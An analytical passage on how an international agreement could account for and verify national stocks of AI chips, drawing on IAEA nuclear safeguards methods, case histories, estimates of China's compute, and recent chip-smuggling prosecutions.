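| Explanation | Listed but not found | Found but not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Past customs but not yet installed | 2,600 | 0 |
| Sent abroad for repair, or replacements received, without an entry | 1,700 | 1,200 |
| Scrapped without a certificate | 500 | 0 |
| Declared by both owner and landlord | 700 | 0 |
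| Serial number typed wrongly | 300 | 300 |
| No explanation | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 6,000 | 1,500 |

The explanations account for all but 200 chips, enough to fill 25 servers. Some of these explanations are still unverified. The 2,600 chips that had cleared customs equal about eight days' imports, which is plausible, but a shipping document does not prove that a box contains chips. Inspectors would have to see those chips installed before closing the entry. They may never be able to verify that the 500 chips without a certificate were scrapped, so a cautious inspector would count 700 chips as unexplained.

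Converting chips into H100e could create a gap even when no chip is missing. If one ledger counted each Google TPUv7 as 2.3 H100e and another counted it as 2.33, their totals for a million TPUv7s would differ by 30,000 H100e. Recording chips as the wrong model or changing the agreed conversion rate could have a larger effect.

Nuclear inspectors also have a conversion unit, the effective kilogram, which accounts for uranium enrichment. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 5% counts as 0.25 effective kilograms. The IAEA uses this unit to decide, for example, whether a place that holds nuclear material counts as a facility. Places that use smaller amounts can share one catch-all balance area for the whole state. But operators keep their accounts in grams of plutonium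 and uranium. Chip accounts could work the same way, with a separate count for each model. Inspectors would convert to H100e only to judge how much a shortfall mattered, or whether a holding was small enough to go in the catch-all area.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors cannot read the serial number of every chip in a large country, but checking a random sample is enough. The formula for sampling containers of plutonium, n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), also works for chips. Here n is the number of chips to check, N is the number declared, D is the number missing or false, and β is the accepted chance that the sample includes none of those D chips. If inspectors check a fraction n/N of the chips at random, each missing or false chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all D stay out is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

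For 100,000 declared chips and a 5% chance of missing the problem, the results are as follows.

| Chips missing or false | Share of the declaration | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,952 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,887 |

The size of the stock hardly affects these numbers if the missing share stays the same. Three hundred checks would also have about a 95% chance of detecting a 1% deficit among 15 million chips, because the chance of picking 300 good chips in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The IAEA's 1982 manual applies the same arithmetic to 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium in each. Inspectors who wanted a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg, or 75 containers, would have to check 470. The manual adds that the formula is approximate and tends to slightly overestimate the number of checks needed.

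Spreading the missing chips over many sites does not help a state avoid detection if inspectors plan each site's sample as though the whole loss could have happened there. The manual works through a fuel plant with seven groups of items and three ways of taking 1,500 kg from them. In each case the chance of missing the loss was between 4.3% and 4.9%, just under the 5% that the inspectors had accepted. For ten data centres with 10,000 chips each, the plan requires 30 checks per site, which is the same 300 in total. Small sites take more work. Five hundred sites with 200 chips each would need at least one check apiece, so inspectors would have to make 500 visits and would spend most of their time travelling.

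Chips come in servers of eight or racks of 72, and a diverter could make a loss harder to detect by taking whole servers or racks. Suppose the 1,000 missing chips are 125 complete servers out of 12,500. Inspectors would have to check about 300 servers, or some 2,400 serial numbers, to have a 95% chance of noticing. If the diverter had instead taken one chip from each of 1,000 servers, checking 40 servers would be enough. Inspectors therefore have to plan for the loss of whole servers, and of whole racks where a site uses them.

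The calculation also assumes that an inspector who picks a false chip will recognise it. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of identifying it, and warns that inspectors may fall short of the planned detection rate if their instruments are poor. Its older manual gives the example of tipping a container to feel whether it weighs about the right amount, which reveals an empty container but not a slightly underfilled one. Looking at a rack through a glass door has the same limitation. If inspectors recognised only half of the false chips they picked, perhaps because the operator had installed substitute equipment, 300 checks would detect a 1% deficit 78% of the time. They would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

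Reading serial numbers may mean taking a server out of service, which operators will resist during a long training run. The IAEA has the same problem with reactors. When one runs through a whole calendar year without stopping, the agency relies on the seal it has placed on the core and verifies the fuel the next time the core is opened. Inspectors could similarly seal a working rack and read its serial numbers during maintenance.

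Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem for sampling than the formula suggests. The IAEA's manual uses a zero-acceptance plan, which counts a single bad item in the sample as a detection, because that plan needs the fewest checks. It suits a fuel store with nearly perfect records. But if one entry in a thousand in a chip register is wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one wrong entry, and at two in a thousand the chance is 45%. False alarms are therefore a problem here too, though a more manageable one than at Rokkasho, because inspectors can trace the particular chip and draw a second sample to check for more errors.

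Samples are also better at detecting a shortfall than at measuring it. If three chips in a sample of 300 are missing, the best estimate is that 1,000 of a declared 100,000 are missing, but the true number could reasonably be anywhere between about 200 and 2,900. An inspector would need a much larger sample or a full count to report a precise figure.

None of these methods can detect a chip that the state has not declared. N counts only declared chips, so an undeclared chip cannot be selected, and reading all 100,000 serial numbers would not reveal a warehouse with 50,000 more. Inspectors distinguish correctness, whether what the state declared is true, from completeness, whether it declared everything it should have. Sampling tests only correctness. The balance can help test completeness if production and import figures come from outside the state, because a chip that a factory recorded but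 the state did not declare would leave a gap. Neither sampling nor the balance would detect a chip that never entered those records or that left them before the accounts began.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The IAEA can install detectors that register fuel passing through an opening in a wall. Its inspectors also wipe surfaces with clean cotton and analyse the particles, some only micrometres across, for signs of past work with nuclear material. AI chips emit no radiation and leave no such residue, so inspectors could not use these methods to tell whether an empty hall had once held 10,000 of them.

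Running chips consume power and give off heat, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could look for hidden data centres with infrared satellite images and readings of electricity use. They note that a state could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. These methods also miss chips that are not in use, since a chip in a box draws no power. Even a thousand working chips need only about a megawatt before cooling, little enough to pass for a factory. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Nobody has published an estimate of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

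Ordinary trade makes chips even harder to track. States must notify the IAEA of international transfers of nuclear material, and few organisations have reason to own it. But companies, universities and cloud providers in most countries buy AI servers, often through resellers. Ansari observes that export controls depend on someone verifying the user after the sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

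Unlike missing plutonium, a missing chip matters less over time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a bomb's worth that went missing in 1977 is still a bomb's worth today. If the stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips that make up 1% of it now will make up 0.16% in two years. They will also be expensive to run compared with newer, faster chips. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer do more with old hardware. Owners will eventually retire millions of chips, and each will need a destruction certificate, or it will be wrongly counted as missing.

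Production is easier to account for with chips than with plutonium. Every reactor that burns uranium fuel makes some plutonium, so a state with reactors produces the material at home. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, so the production term in the balance is zero for most states, and inspectors at a small number of factories could record most of the world's new supply before it was sold. They would miss Huawei's separate supply, which is small but important because China would be one of the two states that mattered most to an agreement, and the factories would be on its own territory.

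### What Baker and Ansari make of the nuclear precedent

Baker is fairly optimistic. He compares the main obstacles to verifying an AI treaty, such as secrecy, cost and lack of legal authority, with those that nuclear arms control overcame, and concludes that suitable preparation would reduce them to a level that states have managed before. Governments would need a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and a limited inspection system set up early so that they could extend it when the political will arrived. Nuclear inspections grew this way. The IAEA's non-proliferation checks began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

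The missile treaties may be a closer precedent for chips than the plutonium accounts. Under some of them, each side declared the number, types and locations of its weapons, and the other checked by satellite and on site, mostly with simple measurements. Missiles, like chips, can be counted individually, but there were thousands of them rather than millions, and they were much harder to move unnoticed.

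Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than what states have accepted for nuclear inspections. The sampling figures make this believable for declared sites, where a few hundred checks can tell inspectors a lot. But his estimate covers only large-scale AI development in data centres and assumes that ordinary commercial chips can't be used to get round the rules. He also concedes that states may be less willing to pay for verification of AI, which in 2023 was a fairly low priority in security policy.

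His review of how well nuclear verification has worked bears directly on undeclared chips. The strongest systems have had no known major failure, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violation. The IAEA's earlier, weaker system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the system a great deal. The other secret programmes also ended, or came to light, before they produced a weapon. The lack of known failures is limited evidence, since a successful violation would be unknown. Still, the history suggests that accurate accounts of declared stock are not enough, and that inspectors came to depend on intelligence tips and on the right to visit places the state had not listed.

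Ansari examines 20 mechanisms that engineers could build into chips or the systems around them, and rates how close each is to working. The ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip that record how much computing it has done, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore reach that point between about 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the present concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes it possible to impose such measures, may not last much beyond then.

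He wants to copy the nuclear system's modest standard of security. A government with physical control of a chip and plenty of time can probably defeat any protection on it, so he argues that designers should aim to make tampering visible rather than impossible. IAEA seals work on this principle. A broken seal does not show that anyone has taken material, so inspectors verify the material itself. If the seal on a rack of chips failed, inspectors could likewise read the serial numbers again, without waiting for new hardware.

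## The first declaration: errors in the opening count

Checks of declared chips cannot reveal the ones a state left out of its first declaration. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem several times, with very different results.

### Correctness and completeness

A state that accepts full IAEA safeguards begins with an initial report listing its nuclear material. A baseline declaration would do the same for chips. The declaration has to be correct, meaning that everything on the list is there, and complete, meaning that nothing is missing from the list. IAEA inspectors "verify" correctness but "assess" completeness. They can go and look at a listed item, but have to infer an unlisted one from other evidence.

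Suppose a state holds 230,000 chips when an agreement begins and declares 200,000. It then imports 50,000 a year and reports all of them.

| | Book stock | Chips found | Shortfall | Chips really in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 230,000 |
| End of year 1 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 280,000 |
| End of year 2 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 330,000 |

The books balance every year because the 30,000 hidden chips are missing from both the opening and the closing stock. Each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so the omission carries forward. The state could also move 5,000 declared chips to a secret site and put 5,000 undeclared ones in their racks. The totals would stay the same, and only a check of serial numbers would reveal the swap.

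By contrast, an opening figure that is too high makes chips appear to be missing. If the state has 195,000 chips and declares 200,000, perhaps because clerks listed chips that their owners had already scrapped, the first full count and every later one will come up 5,000 short until inspectors correct the opening figure. Correcting it is right if the clerks made a mistake. But a government that had moved 5,000 chips to a secret site just after drawing up the list would ask for the same correction, and if inspectors agreed, those chips would disappear from the accounts for good.

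### North Korea's plutonium and waste

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared a small quantity of plutonium. Officials said all of it came from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990 that used spent fuel from an experimental reactor.

Inspectors tested this account by sampling the plutonium and waste that reprocessing separates from spent fuel. The make-up of both depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), conflicts between the results and the declaration began to appear in July 1992. The plutonium did not match the history that North Korea had given for the fuel, nor did it match the waste. The agency could not rule out that North Korea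 had reprocessed other fuel and kept "grams or kilograms" of undeclared plutonium. A few grams would hardly matter, but eight kilograms would be a significant quantity.

Examining more of the waste would have helped settle the question, so inspectors asked to see two sites at the Nyongbyon research centre that they believed were connected with it. On a brief visit to one of them in September 1992, officials saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused to let them return to take samples, objecting that the site was military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The agency answered that it had no interest in military work unrelated to nuclear material, and that it could not ignore the information when its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration.

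In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General asked for a special inspection, which the agency can use when routine visits and the state's explanations do not give inspectors enough information. The agency's governing board backed him. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and decided to report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA (1994) was still reporting on the inconsistencies the following year. In December 2002, after North Korea had disabled the agency's seals and cameras, the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) dated the safeguards problems there to 1993. A decade after the first declaration, inspectors still did not know how much plutonium was missing from it.

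Chip inspectors would have less evidence to work with. The waste at Nyongbyon was evidence about plutonium that nobody had shown to the inspectors, but a declared chip contains no trace of an undeclared one. The nearest equivalent is the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, which inspectors could compare with the declaration. A state does not control that list for chips it imports, but it can instruct the companies that hold the list for chips it makes itself.

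### South Africa's old records

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete. A team of senior inspectors calculated a balance for the pilot enrichment plant, comparing the uranium-235 that went in with the uranium-235 in the enriched and depleted uranium that came out. In the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team reported an apparent discrepancy.

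The probable cause was the plant's measurements of depleted uranium, the leftover material. Staff had measured the enriched product carefully, but they had no formal programme for checking their depleted uranium measurements because managers thought the material was worth little. This left a large term in the sum uncertain. The managers had also calculated MUF for each year, but the team judged these figures too unreliable to use.

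Old records helped make up for the poor measurements. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The team compared the declared output with registers of material fed into the plant, the hours each part had run, and electricity use since 1980. These records agreed with each other. In September 1992 the team reported finding no evidence that South Africa had left anything out of its inventory, although the discrepancy remained.

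Six months later South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then given them up. The state's Atomic Energy Corporation had completed the first device in 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, then took over the work, and by late 1989 the country had six finished devices and the uranium core for a seventh. Workers had melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement came into force. The list of enriched uranium may therefore have been complete, yet a team that had seen every place it asked to see had reported no sign of a weapons programme. The team had also visited Vastrap, a military target range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s but abandoned the site before testing anything.

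After the announcement, weapons experts joined the team. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that by September 1993 the team had examined many thousands of operating records, and that the plant's technical reports described chemical losses peculiar to its process. This evidence substantially reduced the discrepancy. The team judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium leaving the plant was consistent with the uranium entering it, and that the plant could not have made significantly more weapons-grade uranium than South Africa had declared. A separate audit of transfers found that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium it received.

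Some questions remained open. The team had given lower priority to a second discrepancy, at a larger plant that made low-enriched uranium. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal. So even with the government's full co-operation, the team did not reach a balance of zero after two years of work and more than 150 inspections, and instead judged the account to be consistent.

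The IAEA called it fortunate that South Africa had not destroyed the old records. Chip inspectors should not assume that similar records will survive. Nvidia's A100 went on sale in 2020, so sellers following a five-year retention rule could already have thrown away the first invoices. Governments that expected to join an agreement would need to tell companies, well before the count, to keep their sales, repair and electricity records.

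South Africa's case is also more reassuring for uranium than a similar case would be for chips. Once workers had melted down the weapons, the uranium was back in civilian use and under inspection. A state that closed a secret AI project could return its chips to ordinary data centres, declare all of them, and still keep the models it had trained.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

A good count can also go out of date if inspectors lose access. Before June 2025, IAEA staff visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. Israel and the United States then bombed the main enrichment sites, and Iran has kept inspectors out of them since. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, the same month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

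EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium as 440.9 kg at 60% enrichment on 13 June 2025. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium whose whereabouts inspectors cannot confirm. It quotes the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, who wrote in November 2026 that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of visits, seals and camera images that lets inspectors rely on an old measurement without repeating it. Without that record, the agency cannot conclude that nobody has diverted any of the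 uranium.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Grossi said in June that there was a widespread impression that the stockpile had not moved from near Isfahan. If inspectors return, they will have to make a new opening count, and the bombing will be a possible innocent explanation for almost any shortfall. A fire or an air strike at a large data centre could create the same problem for a chip register.

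### Counting chips from sales figures

No government has published a full count of its chips, so the best opening figures come from outside researchers such as Epoch AI. Epoch starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing, subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, and splits the rest among chip models according to what Nvidia's executives have told investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price taken from press reports and analysts.

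A chip count estimated from revenue depends heavily on the assumed price. Jensen Huang disclosed that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips outside China, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hopper chips. That would be about 5 million chips at $25,000 each and 4.2 million at $30,000, a difference of more than 800,000.

Huang's disclosures allow a rare test of the model. It overestimated Hopper chips by 300,000 and underestimated Blackwells by 460,000, so its total of 6.84 million chips was only about 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. But a Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so in H100e the model's total was about 850,000, or about 7%, too low. The disclosure also needed interpreting, because Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwells counted pieces of silicon rather than chips.

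Other companies disclose less. Epoch AI has a volume figure from Amazon for one generation of chips, estimates Google's purchases largely from the revenue of its partner Broadcom, and takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts. The Huawei figures are the least like audited figures, but inspectors would need them most for a first count in China.

On 15 April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its estimates of who owns the chips, which it keeps alongside its sales figures. The estimates include an "Other" category for what remains after subtracting the main owners' chips from the total. Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, so it counted them under both Oracle and "Other". This inflated the ownership total by around 1 million H100e, about 5%. The correction brought the ownership figures into line with the sales figures. Two weeks later, Epoch AI added its estimates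 of chips smuggled into mainland China.

This was a bookkeeping error in a public database that its maintainers check and correct, and it was nearly seven times as large as the hypothetical shortfall of 150,000 H100e. Inspectors adding up declarations from many companies would be liable to make the same mistake. They could guard against it as Epoch AI can, by keeping one ledger by seller and another by owner and investigating when the totals differ.

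### Estimates of China's stock

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to add up all the AI computing power that China can use and arrives at about 2.8 million H100e. About 1 million of that is in data centres abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia, which Chinese companies use remotely, and the other 1.8 million is inside China. A companion article estimated the total from the needs of Chinese AI models and reached nearly the same figure. The two writers compared notes only after they had finished, which makes the agreement stronger evidence, but ChinaTalk still claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

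A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 reaches about two petaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers and about one on 16-bit numbers, so the total could be about 800,000 H100e or 1.6 million. Inspectors who assumed the wrong number format could misread an honest national total by a factor of two.

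Nvidia's legal sales are the most reliable part of the estimate. They include about 1.5 million H20s, a weakened chip. H20s make up more than three quarters of the Nvidia chips that China bought legally, but only about half of those chips' total computing power. The article gives such figures down to the single chip, although they come from the revenue model and carry its errors.

Chinese companies made about half of the computing power in China, and Huawei made more than three quarters of that half, with roughly 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips. The unit counts are uncertain, and ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese chips always perform as specified. It leaves out the smallest makers because nobody has published specifications for their chips.

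Despite the export controls, Huawei obtained processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into a chip, from TSMC through an intermediary. Analysts found one in 2024 when they took apart an Ascend 910B. An inspector who asked TSMC for its sales to Huawei and Chinese factories for their output would have missed these dies, because another company had ordered them from TSMC.

A count of chips could also easily miss dies that have not yet been packaged. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so ChinaTalk's figures imply about 1.9 million dies in finished chips. Others could be in storage, where inspections of data centres would not find them. If Huawei had 200,000 spare dies, it could make another 100,000 910Cs, equivalent to about 77,000 H100e. A baseline declaration would therefore have to cover dies as well as chips.

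Owners may also have reasons to hide what they hold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China for about a year. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, claims that DeepSeek and its parent company also have at least 10,000 H100s, among about 60,000 chips in total. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, that stock equals about 28,000 H100e. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that H100s have never been legally available in China. A company that admitted to training on them would be confessing to a breach of American law. CSIS finds strong evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s, but cannot establish that it used nothing else. In a first declaration, many owners would have to make admissions of this kind,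 and some would need a promise of amnesty first.

### Which sites inspectors could find

Scher and colleagues do not want the first count to depend on owners and governments coming forward. Their draft treaty would give each state 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100e, listing its location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Each state would then update its register at least every 90 days. Owners would have to report their clusters, and governments could buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips into monitored buildings.

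They say this is not enough because a government may overlook clusters that small organisations or individuals have not registered, and may hide some of its own. The worry about hidden clusters is greatest between the United States and China, which would each need to believe the other's list. MIRI concedes, in the notes to its draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, that international oversight of a state's own search might not be enough if the state deliberately undermined it.

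The draft therefore relies on evidence from outside the declaration. Inspectors would check sales records from chip makers and server companies for the previous few years. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Satellites and electricity data would help find large sites, and interviews with technicians and whistleblowers could help find smaller ones. Sales records are the most promising of these sources for testing whether the declaration is complete, but they work badly when the recorded buyer is not the real one, as happened with the TSMC dies.

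How hard a site is to find depends mostly on its size. The table combines MIRI's views with the draft's timetable and its estimates of how quickly a site could reach the prohibited training level of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips run at about half their rated speed.

| Size of site (H100e) | How hard to find | Registered by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
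| 10,000 | Probably relatively easy | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | Challenging | Year 2 | 2 years |

A site of 1,000 H100e is the awkward case because nobody can be sure of finding it, and it could complete a prohibited training run in under two weeks. The first register will also be incomplete even if everyone is honest, because states must submit it within 120 days but the draft allows two years to find the clusters between 16 and 100 H100e. Inspectors should therefore expect to add chips to the opening count long after the first balance, and they will need a way to tell chips found late from newly arrived ones.

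Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be on the register early, because a few large sites hold most of the world's supply. They base this on a statistical curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers. The assumption is reasonable for companies that build openly, but weaker for a state that wants to hide chips. Such a state could spread them among small sites, and researchers' data cannot include sites they don't know about. MIRI also recognises that a staged search gives states more time to hide chips, and its plan would send personnel to the big data centres on the first day to stop anyone from moving chips out.

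### A trial declaration for China

ChinaTalk's estimates are detailed enough to draft an opening balance that inspectors might compare with China's own declaration. All figures are in H100e. The first three lines give ChinaTalk's estimates and 90% ranges. ChinaTalk does not deduct chips that have stopped working, so the fourth line assumes that 5% have failed or been scrapped, with a range of 0 to 10%.

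| Line | Central estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 | 570,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 | 1,345,000 |
| Failed or scrapped chips (assumed) | −90,000 | −180,000 | 0 |
| Combined | about 1.73 million | about 1.28 million | about 2.65 million |

The combined range comes from the method that gave the uncertainty of a plutonium balance, applied separately to the low and high sides. The result is rough because the ranges are lopsided, and it assumes that the four errors are independent. Adding all the low ends and all the high ends would give a range of 0.97 million to 3 million, but the true total could reach either end only if every line were wrong in the same direction. ChinaTalk's range for its full total, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, matches that simpler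 addition and is probably too wide.

The table leaves out the chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Those chips are in other countries, whose governments would declare them. If China listed them as well, the world total would include about a million H100e twice. If nobody listed them, perhaps because each government thought the other had, the same number would be missing from the total.

China could declare any total between 1.28 million and 2.65 million H100e without contradicting these estimates. The difference is about 1.4 million, enough for thirteen sites of 100,000 H100e each. Much of that uncertainty would remain even if inspectors read the records of Nvidia, Huawei and the other makers and removed all doubt about legal imports and Chinese production. The low end would rise to about 1.45 million, but the high end would fall only to 2.62 million, because most of the uncertainty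 at the high end comes from smuggled chips. If the smuggled chips were in sites of 1,000 H100e each, inspectors would have to find about 450 sites under the central estimate and more than 1,300 under the high one.

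## Smuggling and resale: how chips leave the records

Most chips smuggled into China first appear in a seller's sales records. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte announced that it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had shipped the rack legally in late 2025, as a sample, with export permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations. Gigabyte does not know how the rack got to Shanghai and has asked the customer to explain.

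If the rack passed through Malaysia on its way to China and nobody in Malaysia recorded it leaving, Malaysia's books would still list the 72 chips, and inspectors there would find a shortfall of 72. China would have 72 chips that its books did not list, but inspectors there would find nothing missing.

### What changes when a chip changes hands

Diversion, the broadest term for what happened to that rack, means moving a chip from its declared or permitted use or destination to a different one. Smuggling means taking chips across a border illegally, usually with false documents. A government that moved declared chips to a secret site in its own country would be diverting them without smuggling them.

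Owners can also resell chips lawfully, for example when a company sells old servers to buy faster ones. A grey-market sale goes through dealers outside the maker's authorised channels, and its legality depends on the country. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. A chip can therefore enter China unlawfully and then be lawfully resold several times, so its present owner may have broken no Chinese law. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. American rules generally allowed this in April 2026, but the November rule now requires licences for the larger arrangements.

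| Flow | Location | Owner | User | Effect on a chip account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion within a country | Changes | May stay the same | Usually changes | Shortfall at the declared site |
| Smuggling across a border | Changes | Usually changes | Usually changes | Shortfall in the country of departure, unlisted chips in the country of arrival |
| Lawful resale | Often changes | Changes | Usually changes | None, if both parties report it |
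| Gray-market sale | Often changes | Changes | Usually changes | Register shows the wrong owner and perhaps the wrong site |
| Overseas cloud rental | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes | None |

A chip shipment can be illegal in one country and legal in another. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its police have charged four people and four companies with fraud for allegedly telling server suppliers that Singaporean firms would be the end users, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Malaysia has required permits for the export, transit and transshipment of powerful American chips since 2025, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). But The Rakyat Post reports that the Malaysian government admits it has no specific law against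 physically re-exporting chips, which is hard to reconcile with the permit requirement. An inspector would care more about whether anyone had recorded the shipment than about which law applied.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from Supermicro, a Californian company. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send its servers to China without licences, in a scheme that they say began around October 2023. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and that the conspirators had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and shipped on to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April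 and mid-May 2025.

The larger sum, $2.5 billion, is the value of everything the intermediary bought, though news reports often treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors allege that most of what it bought, but not necessarily all, went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. It equates the full $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or $31,000 each. At that rate, the $510 million would be roughly 16,000 chips.

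Prosecutors also allege that the defendants used substitute equipment to deceive auditors and a Commerce Department officer who came to check on servers that had already gone to China. The same trick could defeat checks on a random sample of chips.

One of the three men, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The court will sentence him in September 2027 (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges. His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but the only source for this is Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei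 Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, and the company said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers knew nothing of the scheme. Sun's plea makes it very likely that a scheme of this kind existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China.

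### The Taiwan indictment

In a smaller case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, accused a group of "illegally exporting high-end servers" made by Supermicro and containing Nvidia's B300 chips, a Blackwell model. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the prosecutors' statement of 24 August 2026 and lists nine defendants, including a senior manager at Nvidia and two senior Supermicro employees. Evertiq's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), which relays the Associated Press, also gives nine, but Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

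Supermicro agreed to sell 130 servers to a Taiwanese firm called Flying Tiger. The group allegedly sent 74 of them to two Chinese customers, some directly and others through Japan or Indonesia, and the authorities seized the other 56. At eight chips per server, 74 servers hold 592 chips. If a B300 counts for about 2.5 H100s, as Blackwell chips typically do, that is nearly 1,500 H100e. By the prosecutors' account, this one case would have put more than 1,000 H100e into China, and MIRI's researchers are unsure whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 H100e.

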